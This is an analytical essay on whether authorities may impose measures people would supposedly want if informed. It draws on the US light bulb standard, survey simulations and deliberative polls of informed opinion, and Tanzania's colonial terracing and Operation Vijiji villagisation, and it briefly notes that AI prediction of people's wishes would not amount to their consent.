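# Legitimacy and backlash when authorities impose what people would supposedly want

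## Acting on what people would want: the claim and its terms

Authorities sometimes impose a measure on people who object to it, arguing that those people would want it if they had the facts and had thought them through. Colonial agronomists, health ministries and modernising governments have all argued this way. Philosophers ask whether the argument can justify coercion, and political scientists ask how the people coerced respond. An authority can be right about what people would want and still have no right to impose it, and even a measure it has every right to impose can fail because people react against it.

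A modest example is the efficiency standard for light bulbs in a 2007 energy act, which Congress passed and President George W. Bush signed. Ordinary incandescent bulbs, which most households were still buying, could not meet the standard. When the House of Representatives took up a bill to repeal it in 2011, the energy secretary, Steven Chu, argued against repeal on a call with reporters, according to a hostile commentary from the Hoover Institution. He said the new bulbs cost more in the shop but less over their lifetime, so the government was "taking away a choice that continues to let people waste their own money". Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who led the repeal effort, answered in the House that the government should "let people make their own choices", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House GOP fails to repeal light bulb efficiency requirement* (2011).

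Chu's remark combines a claim to know what people would want with an act of imposing it. The claim is that buyers lose money on the old bulbs and would choose differently if they saw this. Researchers can test that claim. J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox* summarises experiments with 2,620 participants in which the economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky studied how information and prices affect bulb choices. Imposing the choice needs a further defence, since a friend who knows that your bulbs are wasteful may tell you so but may not take them out of your basket. How people respond is a separate question of cause and effect. They may fight a measure that would suit them or put up with one that does not, so their anger does not refute the claim, and authorities cannot infer a right to impose from the absence of protest.

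Advanced AI raises the question again because a capable enough system might predict people's considered wishes far better than any ministry can. Some proposals, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would have a very advanced AI act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought better. Better predictions would strengthen the claim to know what people would want, but they would not by themselves mean that anyone had agreed, or show how people would react to being overruled by a machine.

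### Consent, given and supposed

An informed preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and had thought them through. For a bulb buyer, it is the bulb she would pick after seeing the lifetime costs and the colour of the light. She may also have a preference about laws restricting which bulbs are sold, and the two preferences can conflict, because plenty of people would choose the efficient bulb and still resent having no choice.

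Actual consent is agreement that a person has really given. *Consent*, A. John Simmons's 1998 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides it into express consent, given in words or by a sign such as a raised hand, and tacit consent, given by acting or staying silent when the choice is clear and nobody is coercing the person. A customer who buys an efficient bulb when the old kind is also on sale has consented to that purchase. If the law has banned the old kind, the same purchase is little evidence of whether she agrees with the law.

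Americans consented through their representatives, up to a point. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that voters can agree to a system of government on the understanding that it may protect their interests in certain limited ways. He compares this agreement to a social insurance policy against one's own ignorance and weakness. But he also calls it a more or less blank cheque, so he wants its limits carefully defined.

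Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, opens with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would surely accept it if awake. In another example, a traveller heads for an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who cannot explain the danger in time holds him back against his will. Simmons distinguishes appeals to what fully rational people would consent to, what real people would have consented to if pressed, and what they would have consented to had they been able. He argues that only the last kind justifies anything *by consent*. Someone who makes either of the other appeals is in effect saying that the arrangement is good or acceptable, regardless of what anyone agreed to.

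Unlike the patient, the bulb buyer could answer, and many buyers said no. She is closer to the traveller, except that nothing prevented the government from explaining. Simmons lists knowledge among the conditions for binding consent, alongside intention, competence, voluntariness and acceptable content. The knowledge condition explains why uninformed consent may fail to bind. A defender of the law might say that the buyer's refusal was uninformed, but would need another argument to show that the government may ignore an uninformed refusal.

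"They will thank us for it" is a separate claim that predicts later endorsement, meaning that people will approve of an imposed measure after living under it. Dworkin describes parental authority as such a wager on what a child will come to welcome, and speaks of "future-oriented consent". The prediction can fail even where the hypothetical claim was true, for instance because people never learn the facts that would have persuaded them.

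### The right to decide, and belief in it

"Legitimacy" has two meanings that are often confused in arguments about imposed measures. Normative legitimacy is having the right to rule, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the authority ruling them has the right to decide and deserves compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second meaning to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people accept an order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought such belief made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could.

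An elected Congress passed the bulb standard and a president signed it, which on many accounts gives it a good claim to normative legitimacy. Its perceived legitimacy was weaker. *Poll: Americans Want Feds Out of Light Bulb Choices* (Reason, 2014) reports a Rasmussen telephone survey in which 72% of adults said it was not the government's job to tell people what kind of bulb to use, and 18% said it was. A smaller share, 60%, opposed the ban itself. The gap suggests that some people denied the government's right to decide but did not object to the ban. Conversely, some citizens detest a tax but pay it because they think parliament is entitled to levy it.

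### Whose good the measure serves

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a stricter analysis with three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it does so without their consent, and it is done *only* because the actor believes it will benefit them. The bulb law plausibly meets the first two conditions but fails the third, as most real legislation does.

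Defenders of the light bulb efficiency rules justified them in three ways. The first was that buyers would want the rules if they were informed. The Environmental Protection Agency told buyers in EPA's *Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 (EISA)* (2011) that they would save money because efficient bulbs cost less to run. The second was that the rules protect others, because bulbs that use less power cause less pollution. The act's title suggests the third, that the rules serve the state by making it more secure and energy independent.

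"You would want this if informed" is the only justification for imposing a measure that depends on the wishes of the person who objects. A law that stops a factory owner from poisoning a river does not need his consent, and a state that needs revenue does not usually claim that taxpayers want to pay. But when an authority defends a measure solely as serving the objector's own good as she would see it, her objection is evidence against that defence, and the authority has to explain why she objects to something she would supposedly want.

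The reasons for a rule can also shift over time. In Dworkin's example, legislators may have required motorcycle helmets purely for riders' own safety, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld the requirement partly because injured riders could become dependent on public support, reasoning Dworkin thought very dubious. He also distinguishes another kind of rule that only looks paternalistic. Workers may all want a forty-hour limit even though each would gain by working longer than the rest, so compelling them to keep to it enforces a judgement they already hold.

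Historical cases therefore need checking for motive before they can count as evidence. An official who orders farmers to terrace a hillside may want their soil to last, or may want export crops and an orderly countryside, and will probably cite the soil either way. If the second motive drove the scheme, the farmers' resistance is evidence of how people respond to extraction. The scheme's failure doesn't count against acting on informed preferences, since nobody had seriously tried to find out what those were. A useful test is whether the authority would have dropped the measure on learning that well-informed people still refused it. A government worried about emissions would have kept the bulb standard anyway. Motives can be mixed in public health too, since a vaccine mandate protects both the person vaccinated and those around them.

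### Mistaken means and different goals

Even a purely paternalistic measure can either correct someone's mistake about how to reach their own goal or override the goal itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism illustrates the difference with a man about to jump from a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, we may restrain him without rejecting what he values, but if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, we can restrain him only by rejecting that value. Philosophers call the view that permits interference only with means weak paternalism, and the view that also permits interference with ends strong paternalism.

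Chu's argument works for a buyer who wants to spend as little as possible on lighting and does not know that the cheap bulb costs more in the end. Other buyers had different reasons for choosing it. Project Syndicate's *A Dim Light on Global Warming* lists several complaints about compact fluorescents, the main efficient alternative at the time. They took time to warm up, their light looked odd, they contained mercury, and they could trigger migraines or seizures in some people. In a fitting that is rarely switched on, the old bulb could be cheaper overall, so buying it was not a mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Lights Out for Obama-Era Bulb Ban* adds the household that needs the cash this week more than the savings later. Both articles criticize the standard. The EPA replied that efficient halogen bulbs, a type of incandescent, already met the standard and felt just like the old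 ones, which addresses the complaint about light quality better than the one about household budgets.

The line between means and goals is not always sharp. Dworkin describes three smokers. One does not know the risks, one knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, and one knows them but discounts a danger that lies decades off. Dworkin thinks the first needs education and warnings, and that coercing the second raises no theoretical problem because it helps him do what he already wants. The third is a harder case because he rejects the restriction as he now sees the facts, but might accept it if he weighed them more accurately. Dworkin goes further with a driver who knows the accident statistics and still thinks fastening a seat belt is too much bother. He is inclined to call this weighing irrational, because after a serious crash the driver would admit the bother had been slight.

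That may well be right about seat belts. But the same reasoning lets an authority treat any disagreement about values as an error of calculation. A purchase alone doesn't show whether a shopper ignored next year's electricity bill or was too short of money to take it into account. Dworkin saw the danger in this reasoning and proposed requiring authorities to carry a heavy burden of proof about the harm and to use the least restrictive means available, even if it costs more.

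### What counts as backlash

Backlash, broadly defined, is a hostile response to a policy that reduces support for it, for its goal or for the authority behind it. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Incantalupo, Smith and two co-authors, 2015) limits the term to a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion after an event, and expects such shifts to be rare. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023) instead defines it by behaviour, as an abrupt, forceful reaction by many actors who want to reverse a policy, often by breaking established norms, and treats contested legitimacy as central. For Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, the actors must also aim to return to an earlier state of affairs. The fight over light bulbs had that aim, but a repeal bill on the House floor is hardly an extraordinary tactic. *Climate policy backlash* (Patterson, Kaiser and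 colleagues, 2026) criticises scholars' inconsistent use of the term, so readers need to know what an author measured before they can interpret a claim of backlash.

Stated attitudes are the most common measure and are easy to misread. In February 2011 Gallup told 1,016 adults about a law "to set higher energy standards for light bulbs", explained that it would phase out incandescent bulbs within three years, and asked whether it was a good law or a bad one. *The Public Supports Light Bulb Standards*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that backed the law, reports that 61% approved. Three years later Rasmussen found 60% against the ban. These figures cannot show that anyone changed their mind, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. Reason wrote that people "still" opposed the ban, which doesn't suggest a sudden turn. Backlash differs from opposition that existed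 from the start because it requires a fall in support, so detecting it means asking the same question before and after the measure. Even then, as Good Authority's *Good to know* points out, voters routinely push back a little against policy changes they dislike, and only in hindsight can that swing be distinguished from something worse.

Behaviour is harder to fake, but it can also mislead. Compliance is weak evidence of willingness once the alternative is gone. The EPA cited a poll in which 71% of adults had tried compact fluorescents and 84% were satisfied with them, but those people had bought the bulbs before the phase-out began, so we can infer little from their satisfaction about the buyers who were holding out. Evasion can be more revealing. The EPA acknowledged reports that some people were hoarding old bulbs, a cheap and legal form of evasion, but those reports do not show how many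 people did so.

Legislative votes reflect politicians' strength of feeling at least as much as the public's. The House backed repeal by 233 to 193, a majority but 51 short of the two-thirds that the expedited procedure required. Republicans had made the bulb rules a symbol of federal overreach, and they may have been leading public opinion rather than following it. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) argues that the apparent mass reaction against gay rights in the United States fits mobilisation by elites better than a change in public opinion. A policy can also be undone long after the first dispute over it. In 2019 the Trump administration allowed incandescents that a tighter standard would have removed to stay on sale (NRDC, *Trump Administration Defies 2007 Law & Ties Americans to Energy-Wasting Bulbs*). Incandescents still made up almost half of American bulb sales at the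 time.

Violence is the most visible measure of backlash but probably the least sensitive, because frightened people may stay quiet and people who can vote have other ways to object. Changes in later trust take the longest to appear. People may obey one campaign and then disbelieve the same ministry about the next, and a researcher who stops measuring when the first campaign ends will miss this and record a success.

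### Which cases get studied

Scholars study failed schemes more than quiet successes. A resettlement programme that ends in hunger and flight leaves far more inquiries, court records and books than a compulsory pension contribution that people grumble about and then forget. Suppose governments impose a hundred measures and twenty fail badly. If scholars write up fifteen of the failures and eight of the successes, a reader of the literature will conclude that about two-thirds of such measures fail, when only one in five did.

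Some of the bias is toward success. Governments advertise their successes, and they drop in advance many measures they expect people to resist, so the ones they do impose may be those with the best prospects. Although the studied cases are good evidence of how imposition goes wrong, we can't reliably use them to estimate how often it does.

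## How informed preferences are estimated

An authority that claims to know what people would want if they were informed is making a prediction. Social scientists have two main ways to make such predictions. They can compare people who know a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who know little, then calculate what public opinion would look like if everyone knew a lot. Or they can bring a random sample of the public together, give them information and time to argue, and ask for their opinions again. The first method is inexpensive and covers a whole electorate, but it doesn't show what people think after actually learning more. The second does, but only for a few hundred people.

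### Simulating an informed public

The calculation starts from an ordinary opinion survey. For each respondent it needs personal traits such as age, income and region, a measure of political knowledge, and the preference in question. Researchers then fit an equation of this form:

P(support) = F(a + bX + cK + dXK)

X stands for the person's traits and K for political knowledge, on a scale from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest). F is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, as a probability must be. The coefficient b measures how traits relate to support among people with the lowest knowledge, c measures how support changes with knowledge, and d measures how much that change differs between one kind of person and another. The last term matters because the same facts may win over some people and put off others. Once they have the coefficients, the researchers set K to 1 for everybody,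 leave the traits alone and recompute each person's answer:

P(support if informed) = F(a + c + (b + d)X)

The average of these answers is the simulated informed opinion.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about an efficiency standard for light bulbs, and the only trait that matters is whether they own or rent their home. With invented numbers, and a straight line in place of F, the fitted equation might be:

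support = 0.30 + 0.10R + 0.40K − 0.30RK

R is 1 for renters and 0 for owners. Going from the lowest to the highest level of knowledge raises the probability of support from 30% to 70% for owners, but only from 40% to 50% for renters, perhaps because renters may move out before a more expensive bulb has paid for itself.

| Group | People | Average knowledge | Support now | Support with K set to 1 |
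|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 60 | 0.50 | 50% | 70% |
| Renters | 40 | 0.25 | 42.5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.40 | 47% | 62% |

A defender of the standard could now claim that most people would want it if they were informed, though 38 of the 100 would still not support it and the renters would split evenly.

Real shifts are usually smaller. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten points from the simulated probability if that voter were fully informed. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels puts the average gap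 in the popular vote at three points, enough to swing a close election. He argues that errors fail to cancel when many voters misunderstand the same fact or respond to the same vivid advertisement.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the simulation to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 national election surveys. He found that polls often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because the public knows fairly little on average and some groups know much less than others. In polls, a group whose members know little may express opinions that its better-informed members do not share.

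General political knowledge is a rough stand-in for knowledge of the facts that bear on a particular policy. Many people can name the party that controls the Senate but do not know what a light bulb costs to run. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) therefore looked at specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that many Americans would hold different views if they knew such facts, and that measures of general knowledge do not adequately capture this effect. Some of his evidence comes from randomised experiments. Chance decides which respondents receive a fact, so those who receive it should resemble the others in every other respect, which the simulation cannot guarantee.

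### What else knowledgeable people have in common

When researchers set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, they assume that an ill-informed owner who learned more would come to think like well-informed owners with the same recorded traits. But people do not learn about politics at random. Those who follow it closely may enjoy argument, trust experts or feel a strong loyalty to a party, and a survey that records only age, income and region will miss these traits. The well-informed owners in the example may mostly trust government scientists, and that trust may explain most of their support. Teaching a distrustful owner everything about bulbs might then raise her probability of support from 30% to only 40%, while the equation predicts 70%. Researchers can add more traits to the equation, but only those that have been measured.

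Some political knowledge is just knowledge of what one's own side thinks. Bartels recounts Gabriel Lenz's analysis of the 2000 presidential election, when the candidates fought over privatising Social Security, the public pension system. By election day, voters' views on privatisation closely matched their choice of candidate, mostly because people who already supported a candidate had learned his position and adopted it. Lenz found little sign that the issue had changed people's votes. An analyst who ran the simulation on these voters could find that knowledge changes opinions on pensions, even though much of what the voters had learned was their own candidate's position.

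Knowledgeable people can also be wrong. In a 1988 survey, a majority of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Bartels notes that partisan errors like this are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed. A simulation that makes everyone resemble them could spread their mistakes.

"Fully informed" here means only scoring at the top of a survey's knowledge scale. Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes a far more demanding definition from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. She includes the knowledge people would have in retrospect if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. That is close to the standard in philosophers' ideal-adviser theories, and no survey respondent meets it. This knowledge matters most to an official who expects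 people to thank him later.

Analysts can start treating agreement with their own views as a sign of being informed without noticing. For example, well-informed conservatives might like a tax cut more than ill-informed conservatives do, while well-informed liberals like it less than ill-informed liberals do. If there are more liberals than conservatives, or the gap among liberals is larger, the pooled average will suggest that information turns people against the tax cut, and an analyst who dislikes it may call its supporters ignorant. Ilya Somin's *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* proposes that where well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, neither supporting nor opposing it should count by itself as evidence of ignorance.

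The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk avoid part of the problem by correcting only how voters pursue what they want. As Bartels describes their work, they took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and judgements of the candidates as given, and asked whether the voter had picked the candidate who best fit these. About 70% had. Bartels objects that the loyalties and positions may rest on errors. He is right, but an analyst who also corrects those is no longer just helping voters get what they want.

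### Informing a real sample

In a deliberative poll, the method associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, researchers inform people and measure whether their opinions change. They begin by surveying a random sample. They then give the participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, bring them together for a long weekend, and assign them at random to small groups with trained moderators. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, the participants answer the original questionnaire again in confidence. They do not vote or have to reach a joint decision, so they are under less pressure to conform. Where possible, a control group answers the same questionnaire twice without seeing the briefing or attending the discussions.

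In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report on America in One Room, a weekend event that gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas in September 2019. All but three completed it. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group had 844 members.

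The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and at least 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the members of each party who took a side agreed with their own extreme. After the weekend the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20, the parties had moved significantly closer, or to the same side, relative to the control group, whose opinions barely changed. Some of the biggest changes came within a single party:

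| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
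| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government bond that matures at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |

These are very large changes for one weekend, and they went in different political directions. Republicans became more favourable to immigration, while Democrats worried about the cost of new programmes and about imposing one minimum wage on places with different conditions. This supports the method, because a briefing slanted toward one party would probably not have produced both changes. The parties did not move closer on every issue, and ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

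It is harder to tell what changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues think information alone does little, because earlier deliberative polls that tested the components separately found little or no change among people who only received information. But Gilens found that single facts did influence opinion. Both may be right if people can absorb a figure about foreign aid on their own but need discussion to weigh a trade agreement.

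Participants also spent the whole weekend with the same dozen or so people and got to know them. On a scale of warmth toward the opposing party, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14. Nobody in the sample was undocumented, because all were registered voters, but many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances whose experiences came up in the discussions. A Republican who softened on deportation may have learned a fact, heard a better argument or come to like someone in her group. An "informed preference" is supposed to come from learning facts and weighing arguments. Personal contact can arguably inform a preference too, since people learn about a policy by hearing how it affects others, but wanting to get along with new friends doesn't make a preference better informed.

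### Choosing the briefing

Someone has to decide what participants read. For America in One Room, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the briefing, which set out the strongest evidence-based case for and against each proposal. Groups could send questions to neutral fact checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed with the statement that their moderator sometimes tried to influence the group.

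These are serious safeguards, but the organisers still have a lot of power because they choose the proposals, the experts and the arguments that count as evidence-based. In Dallas the proposals were ones that presidential candidates and other policymakers were already discussing, so a participant who preferred something else could only rate those. This power is more dangerous when an authority runs a forum on its own scheme. An energy department could easily win support for a bulb standard with a briefing that listed lifetime costs but left out slow warm-up times and migraines, even if every sentence in the briefing was true.

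Software may come to have the same influence. Fishkin and colleagues describe an automated moderator that can run many small video discussions at once, which would let far more people take part for much less money. Its designers would have some say over which arguments the groups spent time on.

### Opinions that fade

Most of the changes in Dallas did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July it had risen to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, there appears to be no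 long-term effect on participants' policy opinions.

The researchers do not think this undermines deliberative polls as a form of consultation. They want to know what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and it has engaged with the competing arguments, and they expect memories to fade. That is a reasonable defence of using the results as advice. It is a much weaker defence of an authority imposing what the deliberators favoured, because many of them may oppose the law again by the time it takes effect. It is also unclear which of their answers was the informed one. In July they were answering after the briefing and the discussions, but also after months of a bitter election campaign. The scores don't show whether they had forgotten the arguments, given in to partisan pressure or reconsidered.

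Their voting plans did differ a year later. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. But even before the weekend, participants had slightly more liberal policy views than the control group, and fewer of them had no education beyond high school (by 11 points), owned homes (by 9) or were white (by 8). After using a model to adjust for such differences, the researchers found the unexplained support for Biden mainly among participants with middling policy scores. The raw gap therefore probably overstates the weekend's effect.

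### People who were not in the room

The control group is a useful stand-in for the rest of the country. Its members did not read the briefing or go to Dallas to meet people from the other party, and they kept their opinions. A government that enacted the deliberators' views in October 2019 would have faced an electorate much more like the control group than the deliberators. Fishkin and colleagues accept that reducing polarisation would require many people outside the sample to change as well.

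British Columbia provides a rare direct test of whether people outside such a forum will accept its recommendation. The province convened a citizens' assembly of about 160 people, who met over successive weekends and recommended a new voting system. In a 2005 referendum, nearly 58% of voters backed the proposal, short of the 60% the government had required. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to about 39%.

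The first vote suggests that people will often accept a proposal from citizens like themselves, but the second suggests that their support may not last. Neither vote distinguishes trust in the assembly from liking for the new system or irritation with the old one. In both cases, people outside the assembly could reject the proposal. If the government had adopted the system without a vote because informed citizens had chosen it, it would have had to justify that decision to the three in five voters who rejected the system in 2009.

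### A likely direction, and a person's answer

A good estimate can show which way opinion would probably move if people knew more. Confidence should be higher when a simulation, a randomised experiment and a deliberative poll all show the same direction of change, because each method has different weaknesses. It is much less certain how far opinion would move and how long the change would last.

None of the methods can turn a likely opinion into a given person's agreement. In the invented survey, a 70% probability for an owner means that about seven in ten informed owners would support the standard, but that owner may not be one of them. The Dallas participants at least gave real answers, but 40% of the Republicans still wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first. Participants said which policies they favoured, but they were not asked whether the government could impose those policies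 on people who disagreed.

An authority that trusts its estimate can usually test it by publishing the facts and asking people again. If the estimate is right, support should rise, and some of the hypothetical consent will become actual consent. If people have the facts and still refuse, the authority has good reason to doubt the estimate, whether it came from a regression, a deliberative poll or an AI model.

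## How planners misread refusal: rural schemes in colonial and independent Tanzania

Farmers in Tanzania resisted two large government schemes within a single generation, the first under British rule and the second under their own government. Both times, officials expected farmers to welcome the scheme once they understood it, and blamed refusal on ignorance or troublemakers. Britain governed the mainland, then called Tanganyika, from the end of the First World War until 1961, when Julius Nyerere and his party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), led it to independence. Tanganyika united with Zanzibar in 1964 to form Tanzania. Nyerere's government presumably seemed far more legitimate than the British had, but it kept their agricultural staff and ended up using some of their methods.

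### Terraces in the Uluguru Mountains

The Uluguru Mountains rise above the town of Morogoro, about 200 km west of Dar es Salaam. The Luguru, who farm them, used to clear a plot, crop it until the soil was poor and then move on. Officials believed that this practice and the burning of grass and bush left the slopes bare, so heavy rain washed the soil away.

In *The Importance of Farmer Participation in Rehabilitating Degraded Uluguru Mountain Slopes*, Rutatora, Mafu and Lulandala (1996) trace the official response to 1909, when the German administration declared 277 square kilometres a forest reserve and expelled people who farmed inside it, with compensation. These farmers moved onto the land outside, which then deteriorated. The British later promoted tree planting and ridges of grass and weeds along the contours. In 1945 they began the Uluguru Land Usage Scheme, which emphasised terracing,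 stricter enforcement of the rules against burning, and planting on ridges that trap rainwater. Farmers who refused conservation measures faced fines or jail.

A bench terrace is a step cut into the hillside. Building one requires moving a great deal of earth by hand while keeping the fertile topsoil on the surface, or the crops will grow in poor subsoil. The steepest slopes lose the most soil but take the most work to terrace. Many families farmed several small plots far apart and had to keep growing food while they dug. Grass strips were less work, but farmers complained that they took up land and harboured pests. Planting trees conflicted with custom. A Luguru farmer could claim a plot only while he used it, so a tree that stood for decades would in effect remove land from the common pool.

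Officials had little evidence to answer these objections. Young and Fosbrooke concluded in a 1960 review, cited by Rutatora and colleagues, that the Uluguru policies lacked clear objectives, experimental work, demonstration plots and enough advisers. Temple (1972) found in *Soil and Water Conservation Policies in the Uluguru Mountains, Tanzania* that official policy there had changed direction radically over the years. Farmers who remembered the earlier remedies therefore had some reason to expect the government to drop this one too.

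The scheme also served people who did not live on the mountain. Mlahagwa (1974), in *Agricultural change in the Uluguru mountains during the colonial period*, argues that the British cared about the area because its streams supplied Dar es Salaam and lowland sisal plantations. A government with that motive would have wanted the terraces even if every well-informed Luguru farmer had refused them, so the farmers were partly resisting work for someone else's benefit.

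In July 1955 rioters near Morogoro attacked the police and the local chief. That October the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told Parliament that a local dynastic feud was to blame and that the dissidents had exploited the unpopularity of the anti-erosion works (Hansard 1955). By then courts had sentenced the ringleaders to between 6 and 28 months in prison, and the governor had ordered an inquiry. The government abandoned the scheme the same year. Mlahagwa's dissertation credits the peasants, who in his account banded together and acted as a class. Lennox-Boyd had reason to blame a feud rather than his own policy, and Mlahagwa, who was writing about class conflict, was likely to find it. A feud could well explain why the crowd attacked the chief, but not why the works were unpopular.

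Similar rules caused trouble across the territory. Awaaz Magazine's *The Evolution of Rural Policies in Tanzania*, the first half of an article the economist Andrew Coulson wrote in 1974, describes regulations on erosion, cultivation, livestock and famine reserves. Farmers opposed even the technically sound ones because they wanted to decide for themselves what to grow and how. Soon after TANU's founding in 1954, officials could no longer enforce the rules, and TANU politicians won the peasants' support by opposing them. The backlash was against colonial rule as well as its farming policy. But compulsory conservation met little resistance in Kigezi, in south-western Uganda, where the British introduced anti-erosion rules gradually, with incentives, among farmers who already had their own ways of conserving soil.

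The officials were right that the Uluguru slopes were eroding. Van Donge studied Mgeta, a division of the mountains, between 1985 and 1989 (*Trapped in decline*, 1993). Population growth, erosion and exhausted soil had put so much pressure on the land that young adults were leaving for Dar es Salaam and many households had to buy their maize. The scheme was a poor remedy for the erosion, but the farmers who refused it had no better one after it collapsed.

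### From invitation to order

Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to live together, because a village could share a tractor, a well or a school. At first people took up the idea on their own. Coulson (1975), in *Peasants and Bureaucrats*, estimates that they started about a thousand settlement schemes in 1962 and 1963. Officials could not supervise that many, so they turned to planned settlements, of which there were never more than 40. A government report later condemned these as badly planned and over-equipped.

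In 1967 Nyerere made *ujamaa*, a Swahili word usually translated as familyhood, the basis of national policy. In an ujamaa village, people would choose to live together, farm a common field and share the proceeds. "No-one can be forced into an ujamaa village," Nyerere wrote in 1968, after some local politicians had tried. If twenty people discussed the idea and seven agreed, he explained, those seven should start the village, because five unwilling members could destroy the efforts of fifteen willing ones.

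By one account, less than 5% of the mainland population lived in ujamaa villages in 1970. By then the government had begun to offer inducements. Coulson writes that from 1969 departments put as many of their projects as they could into ujamaa villages, and staff could promise services to any group that called itself an ujamaa village. Many uncommitted villages received a lot of aid. In the Rufiji valley, some villages that officials had registered as the most advanced type had no communal farming.

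In September 1973 Nyerere told his party that nearly 15% of Tanzanians were living in ujamaa villages. The figure overstates the policy's popularity. Abrahams (1985), in *Villagers, villages and the state in modern Tanzania*, points out that the share was highest in regions such as Dodoma and Mtwara, where the authorities had compelled people to move, and was 3% or less in several areas where joining had remained voluntary. Even in those areas, some people had joined in the hope of aid, so only a small part of the 15% could count as having freely agreed to farm together.

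Compulsion was already spreading. In 1971 the government moved more than 30,000 families in Dodoma into 190 villages. In Iringa that year, the regional commissioner, Klerruu, oversaw the founding of more than 600 villages. He also confronted the commercial maize farmers of Ismani, one of whom shot him dead on Christmas Day.

Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, which discusses a book by the political scientist Leander Schneider, reports that Nyerere was disappointed by people's reluctance to move and blamed the peasants for being stubborn and ignorant. He thought they needed education and leadership to understand their own needs. On 6 November 1973 he announced that living in villages was now compulsory and gave everyone until the end of 1976 to comply.

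The campaign that followed is known as Operation Vijiji, from the Swahili for villages. Officials commonly showed people a site, left them there with their belongings and told them to build houses. *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu 2016) describes officials burning houses and tearing off roofs, doors and windows, which also left people with less to go back to. Abrahams thinks bodily violence was uncommon, but the threat of it was constant. The new villages typically had well over a thousand people, compared with an average of 360 in the ujamaa villages of 1973, and were seldom the small groups of willing neighbours that Nyerere had described.

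Some people left again, and by late 1974 officials in the western regions were planning to send "runaway villagers" home. As plantings fell, most districts revived colonial by-laws that set a minimum acreage for each farmer, the kind of rule TANU had won support by opposing twenty years earlier. Dodoma planned to bar farmers from buses, trains and planes unless they carried a TANU card showing that they had cultivated six acres for each wife.

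Peasants also refused more quietly, by staying in the village but neglecting the communal plots. By 1979 about 90% of peasants had moved, according to Makamu, but these plots produced only 5% of the country's agricultural output.

### How many people moved, and what happened to farming

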